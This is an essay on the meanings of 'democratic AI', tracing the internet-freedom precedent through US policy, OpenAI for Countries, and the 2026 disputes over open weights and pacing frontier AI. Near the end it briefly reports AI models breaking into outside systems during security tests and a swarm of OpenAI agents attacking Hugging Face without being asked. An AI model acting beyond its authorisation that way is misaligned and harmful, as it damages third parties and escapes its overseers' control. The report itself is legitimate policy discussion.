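Rød and Weidmann reasoned that if the internet threatens dictators, the governments most afraid of public opinion should be the slowest to introduce it. They found the opposite in data on 81 autocracies between 1993 and 2010. A rise of ten points on a 100-point scale of press censorship was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more of the population online a year later. That increase is small, but on average only about 5% of people in these countries were online. The result held after they controlled for national wealth, civil war, population and the age of the regime. They conclude that censoring governments expanded the internet because they expected to control it and to use it to identify their opponents.

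They then tested whether autocracies with more internet users were more likely to move towards democracy, and found no clear effect in either direction. The margin of error is too wide to show that the internet makes no difference. For a country where internet use is ten percentage points higher, it runs from about 40% lower odds of democratic change to about 40% higher odds.

Rød and Weidmann's simple count for 2006 to 2010 gives a similar impression. Among autocracies with less internet use than the median, they counted 11 moves towards democracy and none away from it. Among those with more, they counted seven moves towards democracy, including Malaysia's in 2008, and eight away from it. These counts are evidence against the idea that the internet dependably brings democracy, but they're poor evidence that the internet prevents it. The numbers are small, and autocracies with many users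 tend to be richer, which may itself help their rulers survive. The data also end just before the Arab uprisings of 2011, in which the role of social media attracted the most attention.

Later studies have mostly found that new media had little effect on national institutions. In *A Time-Series, Multinational Analysis of Democratic Forecasts and Emerging Media Diffusion, 1994–2014*, Mays and Groshek used data for 2004 to 2014 to repeat an earlier study of 72 countries, and added mobile phones. Both studies found very limited evidence that new media made countries more democratic.

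There is better evidence that the internet helps people to act. *From the web to the streets* (2017) found that internet use made protests more likely in authoritarian states, though not in democracies, where information already flowed fairly freely. Yeandle's *Mobile Internet and the Quality of Elections in Low-Income Democracies* compared polling stations in Malawi, which holds competitive elections, before and after fast mobile internet reached them. In the newly connected areas, the ruling party's vote share and election irregularities both fell. By contrast, Innovations for Poverty Action's *Technology of Liberation or Control?* found that in Myanmar the effect on protest disappeared as the government eroded internet freedom, and that over the long run internet access was associated with more political violence and military control.

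These results suggest that the internet strengthens people who already have some room to act, and that governments can take that advantage away. Goldsmith's account of the Arab uprisings fits this. American-sponsored organisations had trained many of the activists in digital tools, but within a few years the surviving regimes had learned to shut down networks, watch protesters and flood social media with fake supporters.

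The contest continues in Russia, where censorship and network disruptions have intensified since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine (D'Ortona, Lehne and Zhuang, *Towards a Russian Internet?*, 2026). Many Russians use virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt their traffic and carry it past the censors. According to the Carnegie Endowment, emigrant programmers design new VPNs to evade the censorship and update them after each attempt to block them. In 2025 the Russian regulator was ordered to develop ways to recognise and filter VPN traffic.

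### Washington leaves the coalition

In June 2025, *Tunnel Vision* (Baker, Berglund and colleagues, 2025) still described democratic governments as supporters of anti-censorship tools. But the United States soon ended its commitment to the diplomatic side of the programme. On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered the country to leave 66 international bodies, including the Freedom Online Coalition (Federal Register, 2026). The coalition received formal notice on 10 February, expressed regret, and said that it would carry on and that the United States could return (Freedom Online Coalition, 2026).

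Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the bodies on the list "actively seek to constrain American sovereignty" (TechRadar, *US withdraws from internet freedom bodies it deems "wasteful, ineffective and harmful"*). Clinton, by contrast, had argued that an open internet served American interests. The withdrawal did not in itself stop American funding for anti-censorship tools, but it removed the largest backer of what *Trump Ends America's Leadership on Internet Freedom* (Komaitis, 2026) calls the only alliance explicitly committed to defending human rights and openness online.

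Support for the old policy crosses party lines. The Bush Center's *Global Internet Freedom Needs a Champion* calls on the United States to lead again, and warns that Iran's government has learned to jam satellite internet signals. Diamond had hoped in 2010 that satellites would let people bypass national networks altogether.

### What passed into the talk of AI

Several parts of the argument have returned with little change:

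- The world divides into a free technology and an authoritarian one. Clinton warned of an "information curtain" descending across much of the world, and OpenAI contrasts American AI with AI that the Chinese Communist Party controls.
- National interest, profit and principle all point the same way.
- Connecting to American technology is the route to prosperity. Clinton's "on-ramp" has a close relative in OpenAI's "rails".
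- Wide access helps people without money or connections. Clinton called the internet "a great equalizer".

Some of the objections to the promise of internet freedom also apply to AI chatbots. Rød and Weidmann point out that many autocracies run the companies that provide internet service, and can therefore monitor their customers. A government that hosts a national chatbot may be able to read what its citizens ask. Chen and Yang's results suggest that an uncensored chatbot would do little for people who never think to ask it about politics. But asking a question takes less effort than finding a foreign newspaper, so a chatbot might overcome some of that indifference.

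Other parts of the old argument do not fit AI. Internet freedom policy supported individuals against governments that censored them, and the State Department paid for software those governments wanted to block. OpenAI makes its offer to the governments themselves. A censoring government has far less reason to fear a product it helped commission, so the offer is easier to accept but less likely to make people freer.

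Diamond's argument also depended on people talking to each other. He stressed that the internet, unlike radio and television, lets every user publish, reply and organise. A chatbot mainly answers one person at a time, and its developer shapes the answers. It may inform a dissident or help her write a leaflet, but she will still need another network to find allies.

The costs are also very different. Two journalists could start Malaysiakini for $9,000 because they needed only a website, where they could publish what they liked. Journalists today could build a news service on someone else's AI model fairly cheaply, but they could not afford to train a rival to the best models. Wide use of AI could therefore leave nearly everyone dependent on a few companies, even though wide use of the internet produced many independent publishers.

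This dependence gives the provider a power that nobody had over the internet as a whole. When Google withdrew its search service from mainland China in 2010, many Chinese users were upset at being left with more heavily censored rivals such as Baidu, but the rest of the internet kept running. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it from an entire country or change its answers overnight for every user, and its home government might order it to do either. Unless it runs open-weights models, a country that adopts democratic AI has to trust the democracy that supplies it to stay democratic and to keep providing access.

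## Democratic AI in the texts of Washington and OpenAI

American officials wrote about AI and democracy for several years before OpenAI offered "democratic AI" to other countries, but they used "democratic" differently. In the government's texts, democratic values are mostly rules for American agencies that use AI. OpenAI first used the word to describe the AI itself, and has since applied it to access, to elected governments and to the bodies that oversee them.

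### Rules for the government's own use

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) advised the president and Congress on developing AI for defence. Its *Final Report* (2021) discusses democratic values in its military half, in a chapter on privacy, civil liberties and civil rights. The chapter describes "techno-authoritarian governance" as gaining ground abroad and says the United States should remain a "beacon of democratic values". According to the website Chinascope, the report recommends that the country present "a democratic model of AI use for national security". Here "democratic" describes how a government uses AI, not the AI itself, so an intelligence agency could break rules on privacy and civil liberties with an American model or follow them with a foreign one.

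None of the four senses quite covers this. Democratic values in behaviour comes closest, because those values include limits on state power, but the commission was concerned with what officials do with a model, regardless of how the model answers. The commission's other uses fit the senses more easily. It wanted a national research infrastructure that "democratizes access to the resources that fuel AI", which is wide distribution among American researchers. It also wanted America to lead, partly to "defend free people and free societies" (quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, 2021).

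In October 2024, President Biden issued the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), which required any national security use of AI to respect democratic values. It listed these as openness about the use of AI, privacy, safety, human rights, and civil rights and liberties. The list does not include elections or public consultation. But the memorandum did require agencies to work under a framework of prohibited uses, make a yearly inventory of their high-impact uses and protect whistleblowers. An inspector could check whether they did so, but the public often could not, and the memorandum lists the secrecy of such work among the risks.

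Biden also argued that AI should come from democracies, warning that democratic norms would erode worldwide if the United States gave up its technological edge. But he wanted the country to judge its success by its role in building international norms and institutions as well as by its technology, and to promote "equitable access to AI's benefits".

In July 2025 the Trump administration shifted the focus from how officials behave to how models answer. One heading in the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) calls for frontier AI that protects "Free Speech and American Values". Under the plan, federal agencies would contract only with large language model developers who keep their models "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The government's standards institute would remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance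 on AI risk. The institute's AI centre would test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. These proposals concern democratic values in how models behave, which researchers can check by questioning the models.

Two parts of the plan are in some tension. The administration promised that government policy would not interfere with free expression in AI, but it also made the political slant of a model's answers a condition of federal contracts. Although a government may choose what it buys, whoever judges what is "objective" gains influence over a model that the company may also sell to everyone else.

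Goldsmith complained that the internet freedom programme presented a specifically American idea of free speech as if it belonged to all democracies. The 2025 plan avoids this criticism by calling its values American, but the label also makes it harder for other democracies to sign up to the plan. A German minister, for example, could accept everything on Biden's list and still reject American rules on hate speech.

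Abroad, the administration cared mostly that the AI in use was American, and it treated wide distribution as a way to spread American technology. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* describes Commerce Department programmes to sell allies complete packages of American hardware, models, software and applications. The administration also supported open-weights models, partly because they could become global standards, which would give them "geostrategic value".

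### Altman's two futures

OpenAI began in 2015 with a promise to develop AI that would benefit humanity as a whole, with no mention of any particular country. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) restates the company's mission, which is still to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most work at least as well as people) "benefits all of humanity". In 2023, OpenAI also paid for experiments in democratic input, which tested ways for the public to help write rules for AI.

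In July 2024 Altman tied the promise to the United States and its allies. His *Washington Post* essay, *Who will control the future of AI?*, described two possible futures, in passages quoted in *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (Ma, 2024). In the first, these countries would build "a global AI that spreads the technology's benefits". In the second, nations or movements that "don't share our values" would use AI to entrench their power. "There is no third option," Altman wrote. He told Axios that he meant "small 'd' democratic", to avoid being taken for a supporter of the Democratic Party.

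This ties AI's democratic origin to wide distribution and treats hoarding as a sign of authoritarian AI. Altman predicted that authoritarian regimes would "keep a close hold" on AI's benefits for science, health and education, according to Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*. Chinese developers then gave away the weights of many of their models. By July 2026 the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, was asking Washington for tighter controls on the chips and techniques that helped China develop powerful open-weights models, as Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports. Within two years of Altman's prediction, a government could no longer tell the two sides apart by which one shared its technology with outsiders, though the Chinese state may still keep a good deal to itself and releasing weights is not the same as sharing power.

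Altman set out four tasks for the United States:

- Protect model weights and training data from thieves.
- Build far more data centres and power plants.
- Practise "commercial diplomacy", which includes export controls, rules on foreign investment, and rules on the chips and data that foreign data centres may hold.
- Find a way to set world norms, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency or on ICANN, the body that manages internet names.

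Only the last of these is about who decides, and citizens elect neither of the bodies he named. Altman also left the public out when he explained why democratic AI was ahead. He wrote that the American political system had empowered companies, entrepreneurs and academics to "research, innovate, and build". That may well be true, but it would be true even if the public had no say in what they built.

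### The definition of May 2025, clause by clause

OpenAI defined "democratic AI" when it launched OpenAI for Countries on 7 May 2025. The programme extends Stargate, a $500 billion American data-centre project that OpenAI announced with Oracle and SoftBank, and initially aimed at ten countries or regions. OpenAI wrote that democratic AI means developing, using and deploying AI that "protects and incorporates long-standing democratic principles". Because the definition itself uses the word "democratic", the meaning has to come from the three examples that follow and from a sentence about the American government.

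The first example is "the freedom for people to choose how they work with and direct AI". This is a customer's freedom to choose how to use a tool, although "direct" could at first suggest a public that governs AI, which would be democratic input. A user can tell ChatGPT to be brief or to argue the other side of a case, and still have no part in deciding what it refuses to discuss. The clause belongs to wide distribution, in the modest sense that each user controls their own use. Under the programme, users compete with governments even for this control, because governments commission the national versions.

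The second is "the prevention of government use of AI to amass control". This is a limit on state power, so it belongs to democratic values in behaviour, at least if the model itself refuses to help. The promise is unusual because it restrains OpenAI's customers, which here are governments. The announcement did not explain how OpenAI would enforce it. Nine months later, OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) partly answered that question. OpenAI undertook not to let its models enable persecution or mass surveillance, or erode participation in civic life, in any deployment, and to tell ChatGPT's users when it left something out to satisfy local law. The company both writes these rules and judges whether it has kept them.

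The third example, "a free market that ensures free competition", is the hardest to match to one sense of the phrase. The nearest is wide distribution, since competition can bring in more builders and spread the profits. But free markets are not part of V-Dem's definition of an electoral or a liberal democracy, and some markets end up with one or two dominant firms. There is reason to expect that here, because OpenAI's announcement describes partner countries investing in "a global, growing network effect for democratic AI". A network effect makes a product more valuable as more people adopt it, which tends to keep the largest supplier the largest.

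"Likewise," OpenAI continued, "partnering closely with the US government is the best way to advance democratic AI." Here "democratic" refers to the AI's provenance, but by writing "likewise," OpenAI treats an alliance with one government as though it were a principle of the same kind as the earlier examples. The alliance is hard to reconcile with the second example, because a rule against governments that amass control ought to cover Washington too. Axios reported that OpenAI would work with the American government, which controls exports, to determine where its technology could go.

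OpenAI again presented wide distribution as a result, writing that the three examples "contribute to broad distribution of the benefits of AI". The offer specified how partners would share in use, through ChatGPT for their citizens, and in profits, through a start-up fund for each country. It gave them much less control. In its security note for the programme, OpenAI stated that nobody would get access to its models or internal systems without its direct approval, and listed keeping the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America as a guiding principle. A partner would therefore have the buildings in its own country, but OpenAI could still change the model.

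Democratic input is missing from the definition. Further down, OpenAI wrote that it was "excited to collaborate on future directions" for such input, but gave no date or method. The definition also does not require a partner country to be a democracy, only that it "would prefer to build on democratic AI rails". The United Arab Emirates was the first to sign. Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries on political rights and civil liberties, rates it "Not Free", with 18 points out of 100, as the Financial Times' *The US government has most to gain from ‘OpenAI for countries’* points out.

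### From American power stations to public oversight

A month later OpenAI published *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025), a policy paper largely about electricity. It proposes a national reserve of computing power, modelled on the American petroleum reserve, and special zones with quick permits for data centres and nuclear reactors. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, wrote in the foreword that America and Europe had spread democratic values by building the world's financial infrastructure and should now do the same with AI. The stated aim is for AI around the world to run on "American rather than PRC technology" (PRC stands for the People's Republic of China). "Democratic" again refers to where the technology comes from, and the paper cites China's reactors as evidence of Chinese progress in autocratic AI.

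Two of the ideas relate to the other senses of the phrase. One is a set of trusts that would give communities near Stargate sites a share of the profits, much as Alaska shares oil revenue with its residents. Local people might also govern the trusts, although OpenAI suggested limiting the trusts' lifetime to discourage politicisation. The other is to speed up approvals under the National Environmental Policy Act, for example through national security waivers. That law makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of a project and usually lets the public comment, so a plan to power democratic AI could have left Americans with less say over power stations built near them.

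In August 2025 OpenAI released its first open-weights models in years and made them part of OpenAI for Countries. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) describes the release as an effort to keep AI from being "concentrated in the hands of the few". This was a better offer to partner governments than the one in May, because they could run and retrain these models without asking OpenAI. In September OpenAI added a separate set of principles for its work with countries.

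During 2026 Altman talked less about rival nations and more about power in general. In February he called democratisation the safest path and warned against concentrating advanced AI in a single company or country, according to Business Today's *AI for all* (2026). Taken literally, the warning applies to a programme whose first principle is to extend American technological leadership. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says ‘Government Should Be More Powerful Than Corporations.’ Which Government?* reports that he later defended his company's work for the American government by saying "we have to trust in the democratic process". Here "democratic" refers to elections and the winners' right to decide. By June, Altman and Pachocki wanted a future in which "many people, companies, communities, and countries can build, benefit, and hold power". They also wanted an international organisation that could slow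 frontier development if necessary.

The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* (July 2026) describes Altman as still casting the AI race as one between democracies and authoritarian governments, though OpenAI was absent from an industry letter that month in favour of American open-weights models. In the *Financial Times* on 1 July, he argued that no single country should dominate AI and proposed a US-led forum to set safety standards. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes the proposal as offering the technology to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". The contrast in 2024 was between democracies and autocracies, but under this proposal an autocracy that followed the rules could apparently be included.

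A week later, OpenAI came close to admitting that its label didn't fit all its customers. It wrote in its principles for national security work that some important American allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". In such cases it would consider a country's strategic value, but that alone would not decide the matter. It would also consider human rights, oversight, the strength of the country's laws and the risks of the particular use. OpenAI did not rank these considerations, so it is hard to predict from them which governments it would turn away.

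The same principles rule out mass domestic surveillance, but the ban covers only collection and monitoring that is "unauthorized or unconstrained", and uses such as fabricating evidence or punishing people for lawfully exercising their rights. This is a real limit in a country with independent courts, but a ruler who writes the laws can authorise the surveillance and narrow the rights.

In *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), OpenAI argues that it should supply governments with AI because democratic accountability needs "democratic capacity". It says elected governments cannot regulate AI they do not understand, or defend themselves without tools their adversaries have. It also says that it is not elected itself, and that the most consequential questions about AI in government belong to the democratic process. OpenAI drew up its principles for these partnerships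 with help from David Kris, a national security expert, and held listening sessions with its own staff. This process was level 0 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale for democratic input, the level at which a company writes the rules alone.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) promised $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products to public bodies that oversee the use of AI in national security. Those bodies would keep control of their evidence and findings, but they would be trained partly by a company whose products they may have to examine. "Democratic" has changed meaning again and now describes the people who check on the government, which is close to what the NSCAI meant by a democratic model of use in 2021.

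### A sales pitch, and the case for making it

The day after OpenAI for Countries launched, Altman testified before a Senate committee. In his written testimony, quoted in Briefly's *Do AI Companies Actually Care About America?*, he hoped for American-led AI built on "democratic values like freedom and transparency". In person he told the senators more bluntly that "we want the whole world on the US stack", from chips to applications. Hendrix concluded that OpenAI for Countries might "merely export Silicon Valley's profit-driven model under a patriotic banner". The Next Web observes that the friendly states to which Altman wants to send American AI are also OpenAI's potential market.

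The wording of the texts supports this criticism better than any guess about motives. In May 2025 OpenAI was specific about wanting ten projects, data centres in the partner countries and partners' money for Stargate. It was vague about anything that would have given the public a claim on the company. Even the promise of data sovereignty has a gap, which the Financial Times comment raises. The Cloud Act, an American law of 2018, lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad.

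A second criticism is that talk of a race against autocracy serves to fend off regulation. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* says the 2024 essay has an undertone that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, makes the argument more generally, citing OpenAI's warnings about China as one example. He argues that governments are giving up safety rules because they believe speed protects them, a belief that rests on three assumptions: that a lead in AI lasts, that rules slow innovation considerably, and that getting ahead without rules makes a country safer. He disputes the first with figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He also argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that unregulated AI gives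 adversaries the same dangerous capabilities.

Abiri's figures are a good argument against trading safety for a permanent technical lead. They matter less for OpenAI for Countries, which aims to win customers. A ministry that has built its schools and clinics around one company's system may keep using it long after the technical lead is gone.

OpenAI supports some regulation, including legislation on surveillance, autonomous weapons and other high-risk military uses. But Altman has told lawmakers that the state should fund safety testing rather than require approval before a model's release, the kind of rule that would cost his company most. In April 2026 OpenAI published economic proposals for others to "choose among through the democratic process", which critics in Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) called a cover for "regulatory nihilism". The Decoder, in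 *Sam Altman outlines five principles*, asks how democratic decisions are supposed to work when AI labs put millions into political campaign groups. It also notes that Altman's principles promise everyone access but don't mention a variety of competing providers, although free competition was part of the definition a year earlier.

OpenAI's case for a democratic alternative starts from the fact that few countries can build a frontier model themselves, so the rest will have to get one from somebody else. Lehane told Axios that the world was "going to have to choose between democratic AI and autocratic". Altman adds that a technology carries its values with it, so supplying a friendly country first is a security measure. If OpenAI refused to deal with an objectionable government, that government could turn to a Chinese supplier, and its citizens would be no freer.

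Hendrix disputes that there are only two choices, since Europeans want an independent supply of AI and India hopes to offer a third way. Countries can also mix suppliers, or retrain an open-weights model from either side. Still, a small country that wants a strong system soon may have few real options, and then OpenAI's argument has force. That argument depends on the restraints holding when a customer government wants them removed. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, whom Hendrix quotes, points out that technology companies have struggled for two decades to protect human rights against the demands of governments. If a government can bargain the restraints away, its citizens gain little from having an American supplier instead of a Chinese one.

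## The dispute over concentrating or spreading AI

By July 2026 the heads of several American AI companies were invoking freedom or democracy to support opposite policies. They published competing plans within two weeks, and Axios described the disagreement as whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or containing it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted democracies to keep the means of building the strongest models away from autocracies, and governments to require safety tests of all sufficiently powerful models. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted powerful models in as many hands as possible, so that no small group could control them. Amodei's plan depends on democratic provenance, while theirs depends on wide distribution. Democratic input got less attention until the autumn, when critics asked who had authorised these plans.

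### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei saw no strong reason to think that AI would favour democracy by itself, because it can improve propaganda and surveillance as well as medicine. He therefore wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in "powerful AI", meaning systems that are smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. The democracies would secure their chip supply, scale up quickly and keep chips from their adversaries. Their lead would give them military superiority (the "stick"), and they would offer a share of AI's benefits (the "carrot") to more and more countries in exchange for support. Eventually, even their adversaries would be better off accepting the offer than competing.

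In this plan, wide distribution of AI is a reward for siding with the democracies. Amodei also hoped that democracies could offer people everywhere uncensored AI that dictators cannot block, including an expert adviser on how to bring down a dictator. This resembles the old hope for internet freedom, although he accepted that the internet may have helped authoritarian governments more than democratic ones.

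By January 2026 he was also worried about the democracies. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, ranks those who might use AI to seize or entrench power, starting with the most dangerous:

1. The Chinese Communist Party, which combines strong AI with autocracy and a high-tech surveillance state.
2. Democracies that are competitive in AI.
3. Non-democratic countries with large data centres, whose governments could seize the machines.
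4. AI companies, which could use their products to manipulate millions of users.

Democracies come second because AI removes an old obstacle to tyranny. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and some refuse. With powerful AI, a handful of people could run an army of drones or sort a whole population by loyalty. Amodei thinks the American constitution would probably allow the government to record every conversation held in public, which used to be pointless because nobody could listen to them all. He would let democracies use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like the autocracies, which rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He would support new laws or even a constitutional amendment to enforce these limits.

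Amodei's worry about data centres in non-democratic countries applies to OpenAI's deal with the United Arab Emirates. He would also ask more of partner countries than OpenAI did. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he says that members of the coalition should have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it. Less democratic countries could join if they met these standards.

The plan's weakest point is its assumption that the leading democracies will keep to such limits. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. If he is right, the coalition would be restrained only by limits its members had put on themselves. He concedes that such safeguards are already eroding in some democracies, and V-Dem's rating of the United States fell in 2025. The limits would have to be in place before the coalition won its lead, but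 the race gives governments a reason to delay them. The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy is against American security interests, whatever one thinks of its ethics.

### The case for open weights

On 24 July 2026, Huang used his first post on X to share an open letter from 25 companies and groups urging Washington not to restrict open-weights models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives the full text. The signatories argue that start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on such models without paying a frontier lab for every task, and that customers can keep control of their own data and aren't tied to one supplier. They also argue that competition among many developers keeps the gains from ending up "in a few hands". The letter does not contain the word "democratic", but its argument is the usual one for wide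 distribution.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, had not signed the letter when it came out, as The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out. OpenAI and Google soon signed. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, but Anthropic still had not signed.

Zuckerberg made a more openly political argument. He had written in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (2025) that a free society has to empower people as much as possible. In July 2026 he argued that the question was now who would have access to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities), not whether it would exist. The Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) quotes him asking whether it would be "restricted to a few institutions". In a longer essay on 10 August, "The Future is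 for Everyone", he said he wanted it to spread as personal computers and the internet had, according to PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg’s Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence*. One of his principles is a balance of power.

Open weights loosen a company's hold on a model it has released, but they do much less to balance power in general. If a schoolteacher and a large company download the same model, the teacher can run one slow copy, while the company has the computing power to run a million fast ones. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future* sums up Rehak's objection to Zuckerberg's plan as "access is not power".

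Meta also chooses what to open. Jewish World Review reports that, at about the time of the essay, Meta released the weights of a model called Muse Glimmer but not everything that went into making it. Meta said it intended to release a version of its more powerful Muse Spark later.

Amodei was closer to the letter than the quarrel suggested. In a statement on Anthropic's website on 27 July, he denied ever having wanted a ban and called open-weights models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He proposed three measures instead:

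- Stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
- Deter industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one.
- Require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

The letter's signatories also wanted legal action against unlawful distillation, but warned against restricting the technique in general. Mandatory testing was a larger point of difference, because failing a test could block a model's release.

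Everyone involved had money at stake. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, explains that Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs an open model, and that firms such as the software company Replit like open models because they are cheap and easy to adapt. Anthropic would gain if its customers could not switch to free alternatives. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American companies from competition but said this had never been his aim.

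### Kimi K3

The argument became urgent in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that rivalled the best American ones and that anyone could download for free. According to Forlini, the Trump administration then considered banning Chinese open models, partly because it feared a crippling cyberattack. Kimi K3 is widely available but did not come from a democracy, so people who had used "democratic AI" in both senses at once now had to say which mattered more.

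The letter supporting open weights appeals to American leadership, but almost all of its arguments also apply to Kimi K3, a Chinese model. A hospital in Rotterdam that runs Kimi K3 on its own computers need not send any patient's data to Beijing. It can keep using the model even if Moonshot, China or the United States objects, which it could not do with ChatGPT. Moonshot's training may still affect the model's answers about politics unless somebody retrains it, but the hospital has more control over Kimi K3 than over any closed American model. An American open model as good as Kimi K3 would provide both openness and American leadership, and the signatories want Washington to help produce one.

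Amodei thinks the weights are mostly irrelevant. He most fears a Chinese model stronger than any American one in the hands of China's army and security services, which could keep it secret. A ban on American companies using Kimi K3 would not affect this. It would not stop terrorists or criminals either, since it is unlikely to cover them.

Kimi K3 is more of a problem for Amodei's claim that chip controls can preserve a democratic lead. He says that China cannot build stronger models than the United States without American chips, but that distillation can bring it to within a few months. If so, the lead is a few months, not the three years in his comparison with swordsmen, unless companies can prevent distillation. That will be hard, because rivals learn from the same answers that companies sell to their customers. Selling access to American models more widely gives rivals more material to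 copy, so wide distribution may erode the lead that building AI in democracies is supposed to secure.

### Attackers and defenders

The most important factual disagreement is over whether attackers or defenders gain more when everybody has a powerful model. The open-weights letter concedes that nobody can recall weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace. But it argues that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models to find weaknesses first. It also argues that open-source software has shown transparency to be safer than secrecy. Amodei replied that the opposite was at least as likely for AI.

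If attackers and defenders have equally good AI tools, defenders have a better chance in cybersecurity than in biology. Someone who finds a flaw in a program can write a correction, and copying it to every computer costs almost nothing. The program's owners can also use the model to check the program before they publish it. Defenders therefore have a fair chance if they install corrections quickly, which many hospitals and town councils do not. In biology, a virus spreads by itself, but defenders must detect it, develop a vaccine and vaccinate millions of people. Amodei points out that even Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for covid vaccines, was much larger and slower than an attack would be.

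The two sides therefore contradict each other less than they seem to. The letter's signatories discuss cyberattacks and leave biology out. Amodei mainly discusses biology, and he wrote in January that in cybersecurity there was at least some hope that defence could keep up. Both could be right about their own examples. But the same model may be good at both subjects, and a company that releases its weights to help network administrators also releases any ability the model has in virology. Amodei cites research by Anthropic and AE Studio on "modular training" as one possible way to make open models safer. If developers could reliably leave dangerous biology out of a model, the case for releasing the rest would be much stronger.

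Open models are only partly comparable to open-source software. A programmer can find a mistake in source code and correct it for everyone, but nobody can read a model's weights this way, and people who have downloaded a faulty model may never replace it. The letter is right, though, that closed models aren't safe just because they are closed. According to Axios, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that summer that their models had broken into outside systems during security tests.

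Amodei wants tests before release to settle the matter. Tests could show whether a model can help someone make a weapon, which is a good reason to require them, but not whether defenders gain more than attackers overall, because that depends on what hospitals, laboratories and governments do afterwards. The tests would also have to cover models from every country, since one untested release is enough to make a model's weights available worldwide. Amodei accepts that this requires China's agreement, which he thinks is possible because China has no interest in a biological attack either.

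### Who would hold the brake

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They expected AI to take over much of AI research soon, and feared that progress would then become too fast to understand or control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing this work. The tools would be for use if a slowdown became necessary, but the employees did not ask for one yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

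They wanted the government involved because no company can safely stop alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that every lab might prefer that all of them slow down, but a lab that does so by itself loses to the others. The petition does not specify who would decide on a slowdown or on what evidence, which probably helped it gain signatures. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, and both companies endorsed it. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought it far too mild for a technology that experts believe could destroy civilisation.

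Sam Altman took part on both sides. OpenAI signed the letter for open weights, although it mostly sells closed models, and Altman said its researchers had helped shape the petition. A company can hold both positions if it wants open models behind the frontier and a brake at the frontier. Altman wanted the government to hold the tools and make the decisions, so that democratic processes would manage them. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed, added that the public and policymakers can't decide anything democratically unless companies tell them what they are training and how fast it is improving, a condition missing from Altman's formula.

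Altman wanted governments to decide, but some elected politicians, who had more democratic authority than he did, wanted the labs to act first. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called on the companies to set up a pacing agreement among themselves immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). They said such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

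A week or so later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Last, democracies would try to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. He calls the middle step "Democratic Coordination", but "democratic" here describes the countries the companies are in. Companies could carry out much of this step without consulting voters. But he also wrote that society must have a say in how AI is used, and that slower progress would allow more time for public deliberation.

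This was a change from 2024, when he wanted democracies to scale up quickly. He now thought AI systems were speeding up their own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, without being asked. He argued that the United States could keep its lead in a coordinated slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race was dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, had already gone further in reply to Zuckerberg, telling Fortune (2026) that governments should arrange a pause.

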